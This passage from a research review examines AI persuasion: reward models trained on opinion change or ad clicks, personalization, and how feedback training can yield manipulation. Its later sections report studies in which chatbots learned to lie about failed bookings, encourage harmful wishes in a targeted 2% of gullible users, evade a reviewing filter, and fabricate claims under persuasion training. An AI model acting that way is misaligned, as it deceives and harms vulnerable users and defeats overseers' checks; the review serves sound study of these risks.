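Some of that reversal may be a statistical artifact. People who give a strong answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between, and there was no control group to show how large this drift was. The drift would make a model that disagreed look persuasive and one that agreed look ineffective. Eder and colleagues point out that only 3% of participants started at the end of the scale, so a lack of room to move can't explain much. Even if drift explains part of the reversal, the experiment gives no sign that the agreeable model was more persuasive.

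### Tailoring to a heartbeat

Unlike a profile, the body's reactions change during a conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions they held. In half the conversations, the model received their heart rate and pupil size after each turn. Participants learned about this only halfway through the session.

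While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without it. Across the whole session, opinions moved toward the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it. After participants learned about the sensing, the gap in ratings nearly disappeared, but the effect on their opinions showed no clear change. Knowing about the sensing may have made people more critical of the chatbot without reducing its influence on their opinions, but this is uncertain because the study had few participants and the disclosure always came at the midpoint.

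The larger problem is that in the sensing conversations, the model received both the signals and instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt. It then asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, which could be more persuasive regardless of the person's heart rate. In a pilot test, judges saw emotional adaptation in almost every reply when the model had both the signals and the instructions, but in only 15% of replies with the instructions alone and 3% with the signals alone. This shows that the combination changed the text, but it doesn't show that the model inferred anyone's feelings correctly. Giving the model the same instructions with another person's heart rate would show whether tailoring the reply to the listener had any effect.

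## What happens when a reward model is trained on persuasion or clicks?

Most of the researchers in the last section tailored text by changing a language model's instructions. A developer can go further and train a reward model on how people respond to a message instead of on which message they prefer. Two large projects have done this, one using changes in political opinion and the other using clicks on Facebook advertisements.

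### A reward model for changed minds

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in Britain with 19 language models and 707 political issues. Simon's figures on conversations and static messages come from this work. The total of 76,977 participants counts some of the 42,357 individuals more than once. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes and rated it again, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the initial effect.

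The first experiment supplied 56,283 conversations as training data, each with a record of the person's opinion before and after. Hackenburg and colleagues cut every conversation off after each turn and trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, from the part so far, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They also had it predict the person's next message, their ratings of the conversation and whether they would give the latest reply a thumbs-up. They added these tasks to keep the model from overfitting, or learning quirks of its training data.

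In the later experiments, a language model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies at every turn, and the system sent the one that the reward model predicted would be most persuasive. This is ordinary best-of-n selection, except that the reward model predicts persuasion rather than approval. The table gives the persuasive effects in percentage points. The Llama results come from the second experiment and the others from the third.

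| Language model | Without the reward model | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.93 | 8.97 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.64 | 9.76 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.62 | 8.89 |
| Grok-3 | 9.05 | 9.66 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.51 | 11.78 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.76 | 12.74 |

The reward model added 2.32 points (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 2.75) across the two open Llama models. On commercial models, it added nothing in the second experiment and 0.80 points in the third, for a combined estimate of 0.63 points (0.21 to 1.05). Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models' replies vary less, so the reward model has less to choose from.

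Such training raised persuasiveness "by as much as 51%", according to the abstract. That figure matches the smallest model in the table, which was the least persuasive to begin with. The result still matters for misuse, because a model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024. Someone could use it without a commercial developer's permission and without having to get past the developer's safeguards.

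The gains might have been larger with more varied candidates. All candidates at a given turn came from the same prompt, so the reward model could choose between two ways of telling a story but not between a story and a list of statistics. By contrast, training the language model to imitate the most persuasive conversations added only 0.26 points, which was not significant.

The reward model also learned to predict thumbs-ups, but the system chose replies only by predicted persuasion. The experiments therefore show that selecting for persuasion works, but not how persuasive the replies would have been if the system had selected for predicted thumbs-ups instead.

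### Adding personal information

Half the participants talked to a system that had information about them. In the first experiment, the language model received each person's initial rating and written reasons for it. In the later experiments, the reward model could also use age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and how important the issue was to the person. About half its training conversations included personal information, so it could learn which replies persuade which people.

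Pooled across all methods, personalization added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points. No single estimate exceeded one point. Here are the four estimates for systems with a personalized reward model:

| System | Gain from personal information | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Open models | +0.89 | 0.02 to 1.77 |
| Open models also trained on persuasive conversations | +0.94 | 0.06 to 1.81 |
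| Commercial models, second experiment | +0.78 | −0.60 to 2.17 |
| Commercial models, third experiment | +0.35 | −0.32 to 1.01 |

The precision-weighted average of these four is about 0.67 points, a little above the pooled figure. But it isn't clear that the reward model is responsible. In the third experiment, personal information added 0.77 points without a reward model and 0.35 points with one. The open models showed the opposite pattern. For them, personal information added about 0.9 points with a reward model and 0.25 or less without one, but by a rough calculation that difference could be due to chance.

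This is the best evidence on personalized persuasion so far, because the samples were large enough to detect an effect of half a point. It doesn't cover everything a chatbot company could do, because the system had no personality scores and no record of how the same person had responded to earlier arguments. It therefore had nothing like the user vectors described earlier. It did have each person's own explanation of their view, which is more than most campaigns get.

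The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. One strategy, which comes closer to psychological targeting, was to connect the policy to the audience's core moral values. It was 0.78 points less persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could, while telling the model to supply facts and evidence was 2.29 points more persuasive than that same baseline. Current models may be bad at moral appeals, but anyone using these models to change minds would have gained about five times as much from asking for facts as from collecting personal data.

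### More claims, fewer of them true

Changes that made a model more persuasive usually made it state more factual claims, and often made those claims less accurate. On the open models, the reward model added about one checkable claim per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. On commercial models, where it increased persuasion less, accuracy didn't change significantly. Accuracy fell much more when OpenAI updated GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025. The newer version's share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower, and it was 3.50 points more persuasive, a bigger gain than the reward model gave any model in the table.

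Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings. Conversations with those settings moved opinion by 15.9 points on average and contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. Across all conversations, the averages were 9.4 points and 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate.

The models' false claims do not appear to have made them more persuasive. When the researchers explicitly told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate and it was no more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making more claims than the models can get right, though people may still believe them.

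Best-of-n selection also limits the damage, since it can only pick from replies that the unmodified language model would write. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because it repeatedly adjusts the language model itself to earn a higher reward. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes small models trained this way, with the change in a simulated listener's belief as the only reward. For a stubborn listener, the belief shift rose from 0.37 to 0.86 with one model and from 0.49 to 0.86 with another. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The models also became more coercive, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief."

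Models trained against a stubborn listener produced more false information than models trained against a neutral one. A simulated listener may be easier to fool than a person who can look things up, so the numbers probably won't carry over to people. But the experiment does show that this training leads to false information if nothing in the reward penalizes lying.

### Training on clicks

Meta has put a reward model trained on behavior into a commercial product. The company's advertising software suggests new versions of an advertiser's text, and *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how the researchers trained AdLlama to write them. All five researchers work or used to work for Meta.

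The training data came from advertisers who had tried several human-written texts with the same image and targeting. For each pair of texts, the researchers labeled the one with the higher click rate as the winner. They trained the reward model on about 7 million of these pairs, using the Bradley-Terry formula that other developers use for preferences. They then used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write higher-scoring text, with penalties for length and for differing too much from the original model. After a certain point, the scores kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant, so the researchers used an earlier version.

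In a ten-week trial in early 2024, 34,849 American advertisers were randomly assigned either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good advertisements. AdLlama raised the click rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, or about two extra clicks per thousand views. This is a relative increase of 6.7% (p = 0.0296). The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 13% for the relative increase, so the improvement is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

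It's also hard to say how much of the improvement came from better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations of their text, and Meta's system favors whichever variation performs best, so some of the extra clicks may have come from the larger choice of versions. Ad delivery is a problem for the training data too. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in clicks within each pair to the text, because everything else about the advertisement was the same. But Burtch and colleagues found that two advertisements with the same settings can still reach different people, so the reward model may have partly learned which texts Meta's system shows to people who click a lot.

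The researchers chose clicks because purchases were too rare to train on. That is a sensible compromise, though clicks were a poor predictor of sales in the beauty retailer's campaign.

Most importantly for personalization, AdLlama's reward is an average over people. Each training text's label summarizes at least 2,000 views. The reward model receives no information about the reader, so it can't learn that one person likes questions and another likes discounts. AdLlama is good evidence that training on behavior works in a real market, but it doesn't provide any evidence that training on individuals works.

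Jiang and colleagues' reward model was also correct on only 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. If the scores are bell-shaped, this corresponds to a correlation of about .22 between predicted and actual performance. A predictor this weak can still be useful to a company that applies it to hundreds of thousands of advertisements.

### A smaller study with the opposite result

Preference training does not always make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages. They first trained it on conspiracy websites, because even a version modified to refuse less would not follow an instruction to be more persuasive. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimization, a relative of DPO, described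 earlier, on pairs of arguments in which one had shifted readers' ratings more than the other.

The 835 American participants read texts on ten political questions. The texts came from one of the three versions, GPT-4 or a neutral source. Imitating persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy stage. Preference optimization added 0.03, which was not significant, and GPT-4 did no better than the neutral text. This reverses the result from Britain, where imitation failed and training on outcomes worked.

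The two projects don't really contradict each other because they differ in so many ways. With about 167 people per group, Dalmiere and colleagues could easily have missed a gain of 0.2 standard deviations. They also chose their training settings by whether another language model found the output coherent, not by whether it persuaded anyone. Their participants read texts, while those in the British project had a conversation. Dalmiere and colleagues also personalized every model's text, so they had no comparison to show whether personalization helped.

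### Can people pick the best message themselves?

A reward model for persuasion could be useful because experienced campaigners don't seem to know which messages work. Stafford's *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* summarizes research by the political scientist David Broockman and colleagues, who found that political practitioners were no better than the general public at predicting which messages would persuade. The practitioners also didn't agree with each other. Advertisements differ a lot in how well they work, so a campaign has much to gain from testing its messages.

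Broockman and Stafford both conclude that campaigns should spend less effort on personalizing messages and more on testing them. Stafford reanalyzed data from an experiment on AI-tailored political advertisements and found much larger differences between advertisements than between personalized and non-personalized versions.

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) found stronger evidence for targeting in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. They tested political advertisements on Americans, used machine learning to choose which advertisement to show to whom, and compared this approach with two simpler strategies. When all the advertisements argued for the same policy, the machine-learned targeting was at least 70% more persuasive on average than the simpler strategies. However, the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies tested, and using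 more than one personal characteristic brought no detectable extra gain.

### Why knowing the person may add so little

Some simple mathematics helps to explain these results. Suppose a system has n candidate messages that are equally persuasive on average, but each suits some people better than others. The system predicts how well each message will suit a particular person and sends the one with the highest prediction. Compared with sending a random candidate, the expected gain is roughly:

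gain = ρ · s · m

- ρ (rho) is the correlation between the system's predictions and how well the messages really suit that person.
- s is the spread of those person-specific effects, measured as a standard deviation in percentage points.
- m is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.63 for 12 and 2.51 for 100.

The top prediction is m standard deviations above the average prediction. Multiplying by ρ removes the part of that lead that is due to luck, and multiplying by s converts the result into points of opinion.

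If ρ is 0.3, s is 1 point and the system has 12 candidates, the gain is 0.3 × 1 × 1.63, or 0.49 points. This is close to the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, though I chose the inputs only for illustration. Changing them one at a time shows what matters:

| Change | ρ | s | n | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 | 1 point | 12 | 0.49 points |
| More candidates | 0.3 | 1 point | 100 | 0.75 points |
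| Predictions twice as accurate | 0.6 | 1 point | 12 | 0.98 points |
| Perfect predictions | 1.0 | 1 point | 12 | 1.63 points |
| People differ three times as much | 0.3 | 3 points | 12 | 1.47 points |

Writing more candidates soon stops helping. Better data about people would raise ρ, but only up to 1, and it wouldn't change s. If people mostly respond to the same arguments, even a perfect model of each person would help little. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their results as support for theories in which people differ only slightly in how they respond to a given message.

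The formula describes a single choice, but a chatbot chooses a reply at every turn, so small gains could add up over a conversation. However, people presumably differ less in their response to one reply than to a whole argument.

Real messages also differ in how persuasive they are to people in general, which further reduces the value of personal information. Let g be the spread in the system's predictions of general persuasiveness, and let p = ρ · s be the spread in its personal predictions. Selecting on general persuasiveness alone gains m · g, and selecting on both gains m · √(g² + p²) if the two kinds of prediction are independent. The reward model's gain of 2.32 points on the open models implies a g of about 1.42. With p = 0.3, as in the starting case, adding personal predictions raises the gain by 0.05 points, to 2.37, instead of by 0.49. The increase is smaller because the message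 that works best on most people is usually the best choice for this person too.

The open models actually gained about 0.9 points from personal information, far more than 0.05. The confidence intervals reach almost to zero, so the gain may be due to chance. People may also differ more than the example assumes, or personal information may have improved the candidates as well as the choice between them.

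### What would better data change?

Values of ρ are hard to find, but *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) provides a rough guide. It used a model to predict the outcomes of conversations about giving to charity. The model's predictions explained about 6% of the variance in people's changes of mind, a correlation of about .25. Its predictions of whether people would agree to donate were no better than chance. These figures measure how well the model predicted outcomes in general, which is easier than predicting which of two messages suits a person better.

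Persuasion can't be labeled the way approval can. A person can read two replies and say which one they prefer, but nobody can be persuaded of the same thing twice from the same starting point. Researchers therefore see how someone responded to the message they got, but not how the same person would have responded to the other one. Jiang and colleagues got around this by averaging over thousands of people, which gives reliable labels but hides how individuals differ.

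The noise is also large compared with the effect. The standard errors in the British experiments imply that people's final ratings varied by about 15 points around what their initial ratings would predict. If person-specific effects have a spread of 1 point, a system relying only on one person's history would need to measure their response to the same kind of message about 22 times to reach a ρ of 0.3. A survey can't take that many measurements, but a chatbot that talks to someone every day might, if its developer randomly varied the replies and recorded what the person did next. It could also use data from similar users, as personalized reward models already do to predict approval.

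How much such a system would gain depends on s, which nobody has measured well. We would expect a gain of 0.49 points if ρ is 0.3 and s is 1 point, but also if ρ is 0.1 and s is 3 points. Perfect predictions would raise the gain to about 1.6 points in the first case and 4.9 points in the second, which is more than OpenAI's update added to GPT-4o. Current results can't distinguish between the two cases, so the small effects of personalization so far may reflect either how alike people are or how poorly today's models predict their differences.

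## Could a model of approval be reused to manipulate?

A company that wants to change people's minds could train a reward model on persuasion, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. But a chatbot company may already have a personalized reward model, built to make its replies more pleasant, that someone could use to manipulate people. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) gave an early warning about the harms personalized language models could do, including fraud and disinformation that draw on a user's vulnerabilities, and persuasion toward a political view or a brand. The paper doesn't test any of these risks experimentally.

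The argument assumes that a personalized reward model predicts which messages a person will like, and that the messages a person likes are the ones that influence them. If both are true, whoever holds the model can influence that person, but the second assumption is weaker than the first.

### Approval, influence and the operator's goal

What a person approves of, what changes their behavior, and what the operator (whoever runs the system) wants are three different things. Suppose a travel company's chatbot can send customers one of three messages about travel insurance, and the company earns $20 on each policy. The figures below are invented and are for 1,000 customers with similar tastes. "Extra" means compared with sending nothing.

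| Message | Approval (0 to 10) | Extra policies sold | Profit on extra policies | Loss from customers who leave | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly note that mentions insurance in passing | 8.5 | 10 | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| Plain list of what the policy covers and costs | 7.0 | 40 | $800 | $0 | $800 |
| Frightening story about an uninsured traveler | 3.5 | 60 | $1,200 | $700 | $500 |

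The company does best with the plain list, even though a model of approval would rank the friendly note highest and a model of persuasion would rank the frightening story highest. A seller who doesn't expect to see these customers again wouldn't care how many leave, and would send the frightening story.

The operator's goal can also change while the model stays the same. In *Advertising Will Change AI*, dfewer argues that advertising gives a chatbot company "a second customer", whose money pulls the company away from serving its users. A reward model trained when users were the only customers would still predict what they like, but the company would have a new reason to want something else from them.

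### The user vector as a psychological profile

Developers fit a user vector to predict which replies a user will choose, but the vector might also reveal things they never set out to learn. The closest evidence concerns text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) recovered 50% to 70% of the words in sentences from the embeddings alone. With only 10 to 50 labeled sentences per author, they also identified which of hundreds of authors had written a sentence, 1.5 to 3 times as well as earlier methods. In *Understanding Privacy Risks of Embeddings Induced by Large Language Models*, Zhu, Shao and colleagues (2024) used language models to infer patients' health conditions and suspects' criminal charges from embeddings.

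These results don't carry over directly to user vectors. A text embedding comes from a passage that contains the fact in question, while a user vector comes from a person's choices and may have only a few numbers. Six style weights can't store a birthday, but they could still correlate with a trait, since someone who keeps choosing cautious replies may be a worrier.

To infer the trait from the vector, a company would need some users whose trait it already knew. Zard describes a similar use of shopping data by the American chain Target, which studied the purchases of customers who had disclosed a pregnancy, then used the pattern to predict pregnancy in other customers.

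No published study seems to have tested whether vectors learned from ratings of chatbot replies predict Big Five traits. A chatbot company would gain little from such predictions, because it already has the conversations, which reveal more. The vector is a bigger concern if the company shares it with others or keeps it after the user has deleted the chats. Even then, tailoring messages to the traits it reveals would be an unreliable way to manipulate the user.

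### Inferring a user model from outside

Someone outside the company may be able to infer a user's traits without the vector, by observing how the user's AI agent behaves. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that deal with other people on a user's behalf. Retained information about the user, called a user model, guides such an agent's decisions. If an agent chooses vegetarian restaurants and later orders vegetarian catering, although nobody mentioned diet, the other party can guess that the user is vegetarian.

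The researchers automated this kind of guessing in an attack called UMPeek, which makes only ordinary requests. They scored it from 0 to 1, where 1 means it recovered every reference fact about the user and made no false claims. It scored 0.619, compared with 0.100 for the best earlier attack. Nearly all the information came from comparing an agent's choices across about 15 requests after the first.

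UMPeek also worked on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, where it scored 0.500, compared with 0.180 for the best earlier attack. That test covered only 60 facts, and the researchers had first confirmed that the services had kept all of them. All the user histories were synthetic, and the memory systems in the main tests stored notes and graphs instead of learned user vectors.

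The study shows that an agent's behavior can reveal what is in a company's records even when the company keeps them secret. It provides much less evidence about influence. When the researchers tested whether the recovered facts predicted the agent's choices in new tasks, UMPeek scored only 0.289. On one dataset, it scored between 0.47 and 0.61 for recovering facts but only about 0.08 for predicting choices. So a fairly good description of a user often failed to predict even what the user's own agent would do, and the study didn't test predictions of what people would do.

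### Approval as a filter

A manipulator could most easily use an approval model to predict which messages people would resent, since it already predicts approval. In the insurance example, the frightening story cost the company $700 in lost customers. To avoid such losses, a company could discard messages that people would probably resent, then choose the most persuasive of the rest. This filter would work even if approval had nothing to do with influence.

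Discarding the less agreeable messages would also sacrifice little persuasive effect. If the company discards the less agreeable half of 12 candidates, m in the formula for the gain from choosing among candidate messages falls from 1.63 to 1.27. The company therefore keeps more than three quarters of the gain from selecting for persuasion if approval and persuasive effect are unrelated. It would lose more if people tend to dislike the messages that persuade them.

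Researchers have already used individual approval scores toward somebody else's goal, though a benign one. Kirk and colleagues (2023) describe a system by Bakker and colleagues that predicts how much each member of a group will like a statement, then combines the predictions to find wording that the group can agree on. Bakker and colleagues noted that someone could misuse the system to present arguments manipulatively.

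However, the company would still need a separate method for finding persuasive messages, and no published experiment seems to have combined such a method with an approval filter. Personalizing the filter would also add little, since an ordinary reward model predicts people's choices almost as well as a personalized one.

### The model as a stand-in for the person

Campaigns normally have to test messages on real people. If a personalized reward model could predict how someone would react, a campaign could test thousands of messages on the model and send that person only the highest-scoring one.

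The evidence that a model of approval could be reused to manipulate people is poor. When GPT-4o simulated the participants in PRISM-X, it identified an individual's favorite chatbot at most 40% of the time, and that tested approval rather than influence. A simulated participant asked which chatbot is more persuasive might even pick the less influential one, since participants in Eder and colleagues' study changed their opinions more after talking to the chatbot they found less persuasive.

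We can roughly estimate how much an approval model would help with persuasion. The best model on PRISM picked the preferred reply in about 65% of pairs, which corresponds to a correlation of about .45 between predicted and actual approval if scores follow a bell curve. In the research on persuasive messages, the higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs, which corresponds to a correlation of about .25 between approval and effect. If the two sources of error are unrelated, multiplying the correlations gives .11 between predicted approval and effect. With 12 candidates and person-specific effects that vary by 1 point, choosing the message with the highest predicted approval would add 0.18 points of persuasion. The same formula gave 0.49 points for a model of persuasion with a correlation of .3.

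Even 0.18 may be too high. Most of the accuracy on PRISM comes from predicting what everybody likes, and 58% was not significantly better than chance. But the original experiments measured effects imprecisely, which could have hidden a closer link. To settle this, researchers would have to use people's ratings to predict which messages will influence them, assign the messages at random, and measure what they then do. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

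### The feedback pipeline

The system that collects the training data is the easiest part to reuse. A chatbot company that trains on ratings can already recognize a returning user, send different replies, record the reactions and train a model on them. If it records a different reaction, the same system will train a model on that instead, as AdLlama's reward model was trained on clicks.

Google's history is a precedent. According to Zard, Google Search improved its results by tracking how people spelled, what they searched for and how long they stayed on a page. Its founders at first refused to rely on advertising. Under pressure from investors, the company later used the same kind of behavioral data to choose advertisements, which became its main source of revenue. Google had collected the data to please its users, and it could sell advertising without changing how it ranked search results.

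Zard also says that behavioral advertising rests on the assumption that observed behavior is a better guide than surveys to what people react to. An advertiser who believes this would want data on clicks and purchases and have little interest in thumbs-ups.

But even purchases don't show whether messages influenced people unless the company varies or withholds the messages at random. Data from such experiments is the most important thing missing from a store of ratings.

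### Who holds the ingredients?

As of December 2026, OpenAI and Meta each have a widely used assistant, an advertising business, and policies that let them use conversations to choose advertisements.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, their annualized revenue was $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). They appear below replies for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* lists the information used to choose them. If personalization is on, this can include the current conversation, past chats, ChatGPT's memory and the user's reactions to earlier advertisements. The current conversation includes ChatGPT's personalized replies, so what ChatGPT has learned about someone can also affect the choice indirectly. If users turn personalization off, the choice still depends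 on the current chat.

OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers never see the chats, and that it keeps ads out of conversations about health or politics. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a separate system in which a language model interprets the chat and proposes ads that might fit.

So far this is mostly targeting by interest. In the example from OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), someone looking for recipes may see an advertisement for meal kits, whatever their personality. But some newer features come closer to fitting the message to the person:

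- OpenAI can now change an advertisement's headline or translate its text to make it more relevant, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026). Nothing suggests that it writes a different version for each reader.
- The company is testing "Sponsored Agents", which it announced in OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Someone who clicks an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent that a business has sponsored.
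- Advertisers can report what happens on their own websites, such as purchases, through the tools described in OpenAI's *Ads*. This gives OpenAI data on behavior, though not on what its advertisements caused.

In February, OpenAI also promised guardrails against narrow targeting. In October, *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email* (Cox, 2026) reported that advertisers can target people whose contact details they already have. OpenAI responded that a contact list must match at least 25,000 users before an advertiser can use it to include people, and that advertisers can't see who matched (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID*, 2026). These rules prevent advertisers from picking one person from a list, but an advertiser with personality data from elsewhere could still target a large group, such as anxious people.

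Meta (2025) announced that from December 16, 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalize the posts and advertisements they see. More than a billion people were using Meta AI each month. Users can't opt out, although Meta automatically excludes some conversations (Nusca, 2025, *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads*). Facebook's revised privacy policy covers people's prompts, the AI's replies and the feedback people give it (Naidu, 2025, *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*). Meta can therefore collect data on approval, but the policy doesn't show that Meta uses this feedback to choose advertisements.

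There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Meta uses a personalized reward model for advertising. OpenAI's list of signals includes neither such a model nor users' ratings of replies, but the list comes from a help page, not a full technical description, so it doesn't rule out such a system. Meta has little need for one because its advertising system already has user vectors, and new information from chats would be more useful to that system than a model of which replies people enjoy.

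### Why the risk may be overstated

The best argument for calm is that researchers have already tested a more powerful method and found only a small effect. Personal information made Hackenburg and colleagues' systems just 0.43 points more persuasive on average, even though some of the systems had learned from real changes of opinion. A model trained on approval should do worse because it learns what people like rather than what changes their minds.

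A manipulator has better options than a model of approval. Asking a language model to use facts and evidence changes more minds than giving it personal data, and a company that wants sales can train on clicks or purchases. If a company depends on people coming back, its approval model may even restrain it by showing which messages users would hate. This protection is weakest against swindlers, who don't need repeat customers, but they are also unlikely to have a personalized reward model and years of ratings.

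### Why the risk may be understated

Nearly all the evidence comes from a single conversation or message, while many people talk to the same chatbot every week. If personal information adds 0.43 points to the effect of each weekly conversation, and 80% of the accumulated gain remains from one week to the next, the total gain would level off at about 2.2 points, five times the gain from one conversation. At that rate, about 41% of the gain from one conversation would remain after four weeks, close to the share Hackenburg and colleagues found a month after their GPT-4o conversations. With daily conversations, the same calculation gives nearly 14 points. That is hard to believe, because it assumes that the hundredth conversation on a subject works as well as the first, but nobody has measured how quickly the effect of each additional conversation shrinks.

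Averages can also hide harm to a few people. An average gain of 0.43 points could mean that everyone moves by 0.43, or that one person in 50 moves by 21.5 and the rest don't move at all. Both cases give the same headline result, but they are very different for someone with a gambling problem. The large experiments dealt with political opinions, so they are poor evidence about addiction, debt or loneliness. However, unusual people may be harder to target. On PRISM, reward models did worse than guessing for the tenth of users they predicted least well.

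The argument about better data is the hardest of these to dismiss. Hackenburg and colleagues' systems had a short profile and one conversation, while a chatbot company may have years of chats, the user's ratings and, increasingly, reports of what the user bought. If the company also ran randomized experiments on its users, it could measure influence directly instead of using approval as a substitute, and the results so far could understate its ability to influence them.

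## Can manipulation arise without anyone intending it?

Training a chatbot on approval could produce manipulation even at a company where nobody wants it, whereas reusing an approval model to manipulate people requires someone who intends to. A chatbot can earn a better rating by giving better help or by influencing the rater, for example by hiding a mistake. Training reinforces whichever behavior earned the rating, and the rating alone doesn't show which one it was.

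Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens with sycophancy. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a chatbot on people's preferences.) For best-of-n selection, they proved that:

change in the share of agreeing replies = n · Cov(A, U^(n−1))

Here A is 1 if a reply agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. U is the share of possible replies that score no higher than the reply. Cov, the covariance, is positive if agreeing replies are unusually common among the top-scoring ones.

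Suppose 20% of possible replies agree with the false belief, and the reward model ranks all of them in the top half. Then 40% of the replies in the top half agree. The highest-scoring of 12 replies almost always comes from that half, so selection doubles the rate of agreement from 20% to 40%. If the language model never produced replies that agreed with the false belief, selection would leave the rate at zero.

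A sycophantic system caters to what the user already believes, but a system could also raise its ratings by changing what the user believes or does. Researchers call this feedback tampering. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), most of them have tried to remove every incentive to influence people. The paper instead examines what a system should aim for when some influence is legitimate. For example, a good language tutor changes what a student enjoys reading.

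### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether ordinary feedback training would discover harmful tactics by itself. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and give each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot toward the replies with a thumbs-up and away from the others, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising. There were four settings:

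| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To lie that the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice | Making the harmful choice, which then went well | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

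The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family learned it too.

In those runs, every user rewarded bad behavior. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that most users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users would reward encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and to treat the other 98% properly. It distinguished the two groups by background details in the conversation, which suggested that the exploitable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The targeting also appeared without hints of gullibility, so the chatbot seems to have needed only a cue that correlated with the ratings.

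Nobody had told the chatbot to manipulate anyone. When the researchers let it write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the encouragement as being for the user's own good. This reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply, so it is poor evidence about whether the chatbot "meant" to manipulate.

### What the remedies did

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity tests, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.

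They also had GPT-4o mini review the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. This worked better, but not reliably. In the therapy and politics settings, the chatbot could still learn harmful behavior from borderline conversations that the reviewer let through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead, which a reviewer would find much harder to catch. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

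### How much depends on the simulation?

Williams and colleagues decided how the users would rate replies, so their experiment shows what training does if some people reward harmful replies, but not how many real people would. They argue that a small minority is enough, which is fair given the 2% result.

The settings also differ in how much evidence they provide about influence. In the therapy and politics settings, the chatbot mostly tells people what they already want to hear. It most clearly changes people's behavior to get a better rating in the risky-choice setting, which the researchers call unrealistic. So the experiment is good evidence that training can lead a chatbot to single out vulnerable people and please them in harmful ways, but weaker evidence that the chatbot would learn to change them. Lying about bookings is the most plausible of the four behaviors, because any user might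 give a thumbs-up to an error they can't see.

Testing harmful advice on real users would raise ethical problems. Williams and colleagues instead point to a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators on lower-stakes factual and coding questions.

### The GPT-4o update

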